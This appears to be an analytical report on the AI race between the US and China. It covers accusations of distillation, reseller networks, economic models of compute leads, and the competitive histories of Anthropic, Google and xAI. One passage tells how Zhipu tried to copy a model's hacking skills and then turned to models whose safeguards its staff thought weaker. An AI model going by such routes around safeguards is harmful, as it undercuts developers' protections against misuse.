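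American officials think distillation explains most of China's progress. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that distillation was the "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

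Some details of the agencies' case are weak. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, and American export controls cut off access to it for part of that time. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, and Anthropic's September account describes only one attempt to distil Fable, by Zhipu. These problems make the agencies less convincing on how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, but they cast little doubt on the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale.

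The White House had been more cautious in April, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that distillation does not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He saw its benefit as a similar product at a lower price.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models, and Anthropic has asked for legislation clarifying that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear.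 Anthropic also alleges the use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which is a separate legal question.

Chinese state media went further, quoting Tian Feng, who blamed the accusations on "technological hegemony anxiety" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused in September.

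American companies also borrow from China. Prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Thinking Machines could do this lawfully and openly.

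Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain from it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. It wrote in February that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as evidence that the controls are failing, and it can point to distillation as another explanation for that progress. The Trump administration has used the issue in its dealings with Beijing, and the April memo came out weeks before the president's trip there, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes. China's government wants its companies to keep a cheap source of training data. Lambert builds open models and relies on synthetic data, but he says that Anthropic's concern is fair and that 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude could meaningfully improve a model.

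### Can the leaders stop it?

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese users reach it through resellers that open accounts in bulk in other countries and forward their requests. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account, another soon replaces it.

These resellers serve many people besides distillers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a market of students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such records from data vendors. A developer can therefore distil Claude without opening an account. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of a near-total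 ban.

Leaders can also make their answers less useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. It found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had still recovered some of that text, and it has since added further protections. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to anyone suspected of distillation, but a paying customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing why.

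If a defence against distillation works, the distiller may switch to another model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to the best model of another American company, because Zhipu's staff thought the safeguards there were weaker.

Keeping a model off the market prevents copying more reliably. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. But a developer that withholds all its best models gives up most of the revenue that pays for its chips. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access to its models through programming interfaces, which is how most distillers reach them.

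Washington could punish the companies instead. Alibaba, for example, has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Uren doubts that the administration will risk the wider relationship over distillation.

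Estimates of what blocking distillation would achieve differ widely. Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if they also close the gaps in the chip controls, so its estimate does not isolate the effect of blocking distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products, while smaller ones would have to generate more of their training data on the few chips they have.

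## Does a lead in compute grow or shrink, and what does a tighter supply change?

Researchers disagree about whether a developer with ten times a rival's compute today will have a larger or smaller advantage in five years. Some expect the lead to shrink, because each doubling of compute brings less improvement than the last and better methods eventually reach everyone. Others expect it to grow, because more compute lets a developer run more experiments, earn more and use more AI systems for AI research. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what to measure. A chip shortage can widen or narrow the lead, depending on whose growth it slows.

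### Why leads might shrink

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers that both start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps its budget fixed, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both get more from each dollar as chips improve (1.4-fold a year) and methods do too (2.8-fold a year), so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 14-fold a year for the other.

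They measure the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove, and take it to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.155. If that error is 100 for both developers at the start, their formula gives:

| Years | Big spender's budget | Its error | Poor developer's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 29 | 53 | 24 |
| 10 | $340 million | 2 | 12 | 10 |
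| 15 | $200 billion | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

The performance gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the developer that spends more has already removed most of the error it can. By year 15 it outspends its rival 200 million to one but performs only slightly better.

The date of the peak depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of −0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years. The growth of spending matters much less. When Gundlach and colleagues let the big spender's investment slow or stop after five years, the gap hardly changed. If they are right, a chip shortage that held back the leader would do little to help other developers.

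Gundlach and colleagues' argument assumes that models keep learning from the same body of human text, that new chips and methods reach everyone at once, and that a small difference in prediction error means a small difference in usefulness. The first assumption has become weaker since developers expanded reinforcement learning, which relies less on human text, and the researchers say they are unsure what happens in that case. Secrecy weakens the second. Their data are mixed. The gap between cheap models and the best ones narrowed on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but it stayed constant or grew when they compared models by size.

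Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the same falling costs but are less hopeful for followers. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more developers reach a given level of performance (which they call the access effect), but also let every developer reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). Whoever spends most therefore still reaches each new capability first. Followers catch up only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s.

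The basic form of this argument rests on three assumptions: each developer's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Dropping the first two favours the leaders, which have raised their spending fastest, keep their best methods private and in some cases design their own chips. Dropping the third favours followers, which can download open-weight models or pay to use closed ones.

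### Scores converge, but task lengths may not

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers as *Meek Models*, narrows the earlier paper's claim. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of task a model can complete half the time grows faster than that.

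A simple model of long tasks explains the difference. Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each step wrong with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. Take a leader that makes half as many errors as the follower, both now and after each has cut its errors to a tenth:

| | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
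|---|---|---|---|
| Follower now | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Leader now | 0.5% | 95% | 138 steps |
| Follower later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader later | 0.05% | 99.5% | 1,386 steps |

The gap between the two models' success rates shrinks from five percentage points to half a point, while the gap in task length grows from 69 steps to 693. Which gap matters depends on the customer. A programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours will soon notice little difference between the two, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will keep paying for the better model.

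Even a large lead in compute gives only a modest advantage of this kind. By the scaling estimates that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute. Ten times the compute would therefore cut errors by 30 per cent and make the longest task about 1.4 times as long. This estimate covers only the effect of a larger training run, not any better methods the leader finds with its extra chips.

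Leaderboards offer some evidence of convergence in practice. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the categories where they trail. A gap ten points larger is associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next releases. Some of this may be chance, since a model that scored unusually badly in one category will probably do better next time. Developers can also focus their work on what the leaderboard tests.

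### Why leads might grow

A lead in compute can grow because more chips allow more experiments, and because revenue from better models pays for more chips. The newest reason is that AI systems now do much of the work of AI research.

AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This automation favours the leader, which can use its best model before selling it to anyone else and has the most chips to run copies on. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI systems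 match those researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

The stronger such a loop is, the further it can extend a lead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 per cent and think it is rising.

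At 9 per cent, the loop has 0.6 of the strength it needs for gains to grow without limit. An initial gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on, so a head start grows towards a limit of 2.5 times its original size. At 12 per cent the limit would be five times the original size, and at 15 per cent there would be no limit. This arithmetic assumes that the loop's strength stays constant and that rivals don't learn the leader's methods. The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it rests on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

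If research accelerates, a lag measured in months will understate how far behind a follower is. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of AI methods has grown by 1.2 to 1.9 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. If AI did all the research, returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A six-month lag would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

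### The growth equation

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts these forces into a model of how fast a developer advances:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^ε

The power ε measures how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sets it at one half, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute. Four times the compute doubles the pace, and a hundred times the compute makes it ten times as fast. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute does research about a third as fast.

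Better models make better researchers, so a developer's research productivity rises as its own models improve. The leader therefore reaches each level of productivity first. Gan models the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of that period as at the start.

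A follower also learns from the leader, so its pace has a second term:

follower's pace = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the spread of knowledge closes each month. A follower that is far behind has a lot to learn, so it gains quickly. This gain falls to zero as the follower catches up, so learning from the leader can never put it ahead.

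### Catch-up time

Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. It can be much longer than the calendar lag, because a follower slows down as it runs out of things to learn.

A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace might get a fifth of its progress from its own research and the rest from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower at first gains one month of progress per month, measured at the leader's normal pace. This falls to 0.6 when the gap has halved and 0.2 just before the follower catches up, so it needs 12 months to make up six. At steady speeds, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u is the progress that comes from the leader divided by the progress from the follower's own research. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.133.

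Gan's full model, in which compute keeps growing, also gives a catch-up time of 12 months for a six-month lag. In the model, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. Gan chose the settings to reproduce a lag and a catch-up time suggested by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 81 per cent follows from those two judgments, so neither it nor the 12 months is a measurement.

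The settings also make the follower very weak, with its own research running at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Under the growth equation, that corresponds to about a sixtieth of the leader's compute. Gan also tests stronger followers, all six months behind. Catch-up time falls to 9.1 months if the follower's own research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and to 7.6 months at 42 per cent. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would run at 32 per cent, between these two cases. A follower with equal compute that learned nothing from the leader would need 4.4 months.

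A follower never overtakes a leader that keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower's own research. At steady speeds, the lag settles at (1 − s) ÷ δ months, where s is the speed of the follower's own research as a share of the leader's speed. With δ at 0.133, the lag is six months if s is 0.2. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an s of 0.32 and a lag of about five months. Even a follower that did no research would trail by only 7.5 months.

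When knowledge spreads this fast, the lag depends more on how quickly a follower learns than on how many chips it has. This may partly explain why the best Chinese models trail by only months. But the equation does not show how fast knowledge actually spreads, and it assumes that a follower needs no chips to use what it learns.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Gan's equation has a single input, research compute. In practice, research needs both ideas and experiments, and it is unclear how well more of one can make up for less of the other. If AI supplied almost unlimited research labour, experiments might become the main limit on progress.

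The AI Futures Project argues that two to four times as much human talent could not make up for a large shortage of chips. It bases this on an imagined thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans. It estimates that progress would then speed up only 25-fold, because compute would limit how many ideas the researchers could test.

That conclusion seems too strong. If the pace of research rises as a constant power of talent, a 25-fold gain in pace from a thousandfold increase in talent implies a power of 0.47. Four times the talent would then make research 1.9 times as fast, a gain that would require about 3.6 times the compute in Gan's equation. A follower with four times the leader's talent but a tenth of its chips would still be behind, but by much less than if their talent were equal.

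Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in what developers actually bought. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rents for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to chip prices. The result depends entirely on how they define compute:

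- When they count raw research compute, a 1 per cent rise in relative wages goes with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. Labour and compute look like good substitutes.
- When they count experiments near the size of a leading model, the effect is about zero. Each such experiment became more expensive as models grew, and the companies kept paying for them instead of switching to more staff. Labour then looks useless without more experiments.

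The second definition is closer to the real worry, since results from small experiments don't always hold for large models. But the data behind it are poor. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments a developer could run the same every year. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and add that researchers may get better at using small models to predict results for large ones.

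This dispute matters more for the overall speed of progress than for who leads. AI systems that do research need chips, as experiments do, so a developer with more chips can run more of both. If labour can replace experiments, a follower can gain from hiring talented people or from using a rival's model to do its research. If it cannot, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute runs about a tenth as many large experiments, however good its staff are. Time can limit the leader too, because large training runs can take three months or more.

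### What slower growth does to the lag

A follower whose compute is growing will eventually have what the leader has now. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this to a developer whose compute quadruples every year. If it starts a research programme a year late, the programme will take an eighth of its compute instead of half. At the same growth rate, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute will match the leader's present fleet in a year.

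If both sides' compute grows g-fold a year and the leader has R times as much, the follower is behind by L years, where g^L = R. That gives:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 1.7 years behind if compute grows fourfold a year and 3.3 years behind if it only doubles. The lag is longer in the second case because it takes more time to increase compute tenfold at the slower rate.

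Better methods shorten the lag, because they make every chip worth more. If both sides also gain threefold a year from methods they share, effective compute grows 12-fold instead of fourfold, or sixfold instead of twofold:

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Compute grows 4-fold | Compute grows 2-fold | 4-fold, plus shared methods | 2-fold, plus shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |
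| 10 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 30 | 2.5 years | 4.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |

The threefold gain is only a cautious illustration. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for leading models that range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With a tenfold gain, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be 7 months behind if compute grows fourfold and 9 months behind if it grows twofold.

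A shortage could also slow the search for better methods, since developers need chips to find them. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year and the gain from methods fell from threefold to twofold a year, the lag for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would rise from 0.9 years to 1.7.

Such changes would take time to appear. Calendar lag depends on when the leader had as much compute as the follower has now, and for a while that date would still fall before the shortage. Leaving methods aside, if everyone's compute growth dropped today from fourfold to twofold a year, a lag of 1.7 years would grow by half a year every year until it reached 3.3 years. The gap in test scores might not change, since the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's would stay the same.

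Gan's follower equation leads to a different prediction. If everyone's research slowed by half while knowledge kept spreading at the same monthly rate, the lag would stay at six months, but the gap in capability would halve because the leader would make only half as much progress in that time. The real effect probably lies between the two predictions, because a follower can keep learning from papers and new hires during a shortage but needs chips to train a model with what it has learned.

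### Three kinds of shortage

The shortage discussed so far slows everyone equally. The next table also covers shortages that slow only one side. In each case, the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute, and both sides' compute had been growing fourfold a year. The figures show the position two years later and leave out shared methods. The last column uses Gan's power of one half and assumes that both sides' models are equally useful for research.

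| Whom the shortage slows | Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Lag | Follower's research speed compared with leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4-fold | 4-fold | 10 | 1.7 years | 32% |
| Both | 2-fold | 2-fold | 10 | 2.7 years | 32% |
| The follower | 4-fold | 2-fold | 40 | 2.7 years | 16% |
| The leader | 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 | 1.3 years | 63% |

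For the first few years, the lag is the same whether the shortage slows both developers or only the follower, because it depends on the follower's compute now and the leader's compute in the past. But the ratio of their current compute is smaller if the leader has slowed too, so a follower 2.7 years behind a slowing leader is in a much better position than one 2.7 years behind a leader still growing fourfold.

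**A tighter supply can hit followers harder.** Long contracts have this effect because they protect whoever signed first and leave others to compete for what remains. Much of 2026 fits this pattern. In Epoch AI's illustration of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of compute could rise, their compute quadruples in the first year while everyone else's grows 2.75-fold. At those rates, a leader's tenfold advantage over an average outsider would grow to 14.5-fold.

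Gan's model suggests that a chip shortage would add little to the time a follower needs to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises that time from 12 months to 13.3. If the follower lost 44 per cent of its research compute, its research speed would fall by a quarter and catching up would take 13.5 months. Halving the spread of knowledge has a larger effect, raising the time to 14.9 months. But a real follower, unlike the one in the model, needs chips to absorb what it learns from the leader, so a shortage would probably slow its learning too.

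A shortage can also hurt the leader more, because serving a popular model's many users leaves fewer chips for research. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer that cuts research from 50 to 25 per cent of its compute takes 22.1 months to make the progress it would otherwise make in 18. The delay is only about four months because the developer keeps adding chips.

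A follower with few customers can devote a larger share of its chips to research. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research, while a follower has 10 and uses eight. The leader then has 6.25 times as much research compute as the follower. If the leader has to move another 25 units from research to serving customers, that ratio falls to about three. Assuming research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader would go from doing research 2.5 times as fast as the follower to 1.8 times as fast.

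But the leader's customers also pay for its next chips, and it can turn some of them away, as Anthropic did in spring 2026. A leader with ten times the follower's compute could cut the share it uses for research from 50 per cent to 8 per cent before the follower had as much research compute.

Leading developers can expand their computing power faster than the industry only until they hold most of its chips. OpenAI has forecast data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts would mean capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. Newer chips would make computing power grow faster than capacity, but growth would still slow.

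Once the leaders' compute grows only as fast as the industry's, their lead over the average follower stops widening. It shrinks only for a follower that grows faster than the industry. A small developer has some chance of doing so, because small orders take less time to fill. If the leader starts with R times as much compute, catching up would still take ln R / ln(f/l) years, where f and l are the factors by which the follower's and the leader's compute grow each year. If the follower's compute quadrupled each year and the leader's doubled, a tenfold gap would close in 3.3 years. If the leader's compute tripled each year instead, the same gap would take eight years to close.

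## Which developers have come from behind, and what did it take?

Anthropic and Google have both caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic had about half of OpenAI's compute when it started to close the gap, while Google owned more AI chips than any other company. xAI and Meta bought chips on a huge scale but were still behind in December 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Since then the leading model has changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and a model has typically led for about seven weeks. The website Globaia, which uses the same index, counts only 12 changes between companies, so in some of the 17 cases a company presumably overtook its own model.

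The table shows each Western developer's lag on that index, in months. The middle columns cover April 2024 to February 2026 and compare each developer with a trend line that rises 15 points a year. The August figures are calendar lags, so they aren't strictly comparable with the middle columns.

| Developer | Smallest lag | Largest lag | Lag in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) | none |
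| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) | none |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) | 5 |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) | 16 |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) | 6 |

Anthropic's largest and smallest lags both fall in February 2025, just before and just after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

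### Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, became the first developer to pass GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had half of Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of that year and 54 per cent of OpenAI's, rising to 68 per cent of OpenAI's a year later. It was further behind OpenAI in cloud spending, with a bill just over 40 per cent as large in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

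Customers paid for what came next. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, with much of the demand in the industry coming from programmers and from companies using AI agents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year when the company had planned for tenfold, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports. (Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.)

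Anthropic then needed chips quickly, and it had an advantage in finding them because its models run on many kinds. Forlini describes software that divides Anthropic's work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. The company says the software took years of investment. A developer that relies on Nvidia has to compete with nearly everyone else for the same chips, whereas Anthropic could also use chips that Amazon and Google were keen to sell.

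Anthropic's draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, along with more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, according to Parekh. Most of these deals came after Anthropic's models were already selling well, so its compute in 2026 was at least as much a result of its success as a cause.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. Anthropic's future supply of chips is partly uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that about $214 billion of the company's $895 billion in commitments is conditional or open to cancellation. Some of its suppliers still have to find the money or the buildings. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses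 if Lambda can't secure the lease on its site.

### Google

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Google had nearly everything a follower usually lacks. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, it had used its own TPUs since 2015, and its advertising business produced plenty of cash. It still fell behind, and in 2023 it merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind.

An early Gemini model brought Google up to the trend line in May 2024. On 31 March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on Epoch AI's index with a score of 144.6, compared with 142.7 for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI took it back 16 days later, when o3 scored 147.1. Both margins are small enough to be measurement error. Google regained the lead in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154.

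Google then fell behind again, and by August 2026 it trailed by five months. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that many of Google's best AI researchers had left, including its chief scientist. By December, Gemini 4 had put Google back among the leaders.

Google's chips let it keep trying while its models were second-best, though they clearly didn't guarantee it the lead. Google could continue because it never had to persuade outside investors to pay for another attempt. An independent company might not have survived the two years after ChatGPT.

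### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and tried to make up for the late start by building data centres faster than anyone else. The company finished the first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, then built a second one nearby. By the end of 2025 the two sites together had the computing power of around 550,000 H100s.

This seemed to work. xAI was 11.5 months behind in April 2025 but only one month behind in July, when it released Grok 4. It came close again on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, when Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios. Epoch AI's index put Grok 4.6 five months behind. The five-month estimate is more believable, for the same reasons as with Kimi K3.

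Musk promised in August that the next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models". By mid-September he described it as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not to the newer Opus 5.1, according to an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI*, 2026). On 10 November he said that the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Anthropic had released a better model, Fable 5.2, the day before.

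Musk expects Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. This forecast deserves less trust than his admission that his own product is worse, because the forecast he made in August was wrong.

Grok 5 is very late. Musk said in November 2025 that it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4, and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. It still wasn't out in early December 2026, when versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

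Musk says xAI's engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs its models. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that this was one reason Grok 4.8 took longer, and that the team also revised its training data. The new software may get more out of each chip in future, but xAI was still falling behind during those months despite having one of the world's largest clusters.

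### Why xAI rented its chips to a rival

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and draws over 300 megawatts. Epoch AI puts it at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic got it within a month and said it would use the new capacity for Claude subscribers (Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*). xAI kept most of Colossus 2 for Grok.

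The two companies signed further agreements up to October, and the lease grew a great deal:

| | May 2026 | After the later agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion from December |
| Largest possible total | nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Early exit for either side | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

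The May terms come from SpaceX's stock market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes. The total comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and the later terms come from Anthropic's prospectus.

If Anthropic's original $15 billion a year had bought only Colossus 1, the price would have been $5.70 per hour for each H100-equivalent, more than twice the $2.35 that one-year H100 contracts cost in March. The true price was lower because the deal also included part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects Anthropic paid a large premium.

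Musk described the lease differently from the filing. In late May he called it "a 180 day lease" that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back if compute got "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. Cape Fear Advisors complain in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that neither company has explained the difference. A three-year contract that both sides can leave after six months would fit both descriptions, but six months of guaranteed rent would be worth much less to an investor than three years.

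One reason for the deal is that Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training. It contains several types of GPU (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*). The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Mixing chips matters much less for inference, where separate groups of chips can answer separate users.

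Reports that xAI was getting only 11 per cent of its chips' peak speed support the same conclusion, since developers usually get 15 to 35 per cent in training. ActuIA cautions that the 11 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well the same chips would perform at inference, which depends more on memory.

The chips were also worth more to Anthropic, which was turning away paying customers. SpaceX's AI business lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of around $800 million, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suspects that the deal owed something to financial engineering before the share sale, but also to a real shortage and to xAI's skill at building data centres. (A REIT is a company that owns property and rents it out.)

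The rent helped raise SpaceX's AI revenue from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, when the company made its first operating profit since going public (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided $5.03 billion, or 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's total revenue. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic provided two thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue, and about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter went to SpaceX.

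Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* goes further and suggests that SpaceX could earn back its investment in under a month, because it built the first Colossus 2 clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure can't include the chips, because a megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's GB300s. It would leave about $5,600 for each GPU and its share of the building, a small fraction of the chip's price.

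xAI's lease of chips to Anthropic suggests that chips weren't what xAI lacked most in the spring of 2026. If xAI had expected those chips to put it ahead, it would have been foolish to rent them to the company it was trying to catch. Grok 5 had already missed its planned date before the lease began, so the lease can't have caused the original delay.

A more favourable reading for xAI is that it rented out older chips that were awkward to train on and could put the money towards newer ones. SpaceX's AI business invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), over three times what Anthropic appears to have paid it. Nomura, a Japanese bank, says SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since the middle of the year, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026) reports. The disadvantage is that Anthropic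 could use the rented chips to serve customers immediately, while SpaceX had to wait for new hardware and then train a good model on it.

By December, Musk was looking to rent GB300s himself. He can start taking capacity back in 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would lose the chips covered by the first agreement by early April. Nearly all of the conditional $214 billion falls due only after September.

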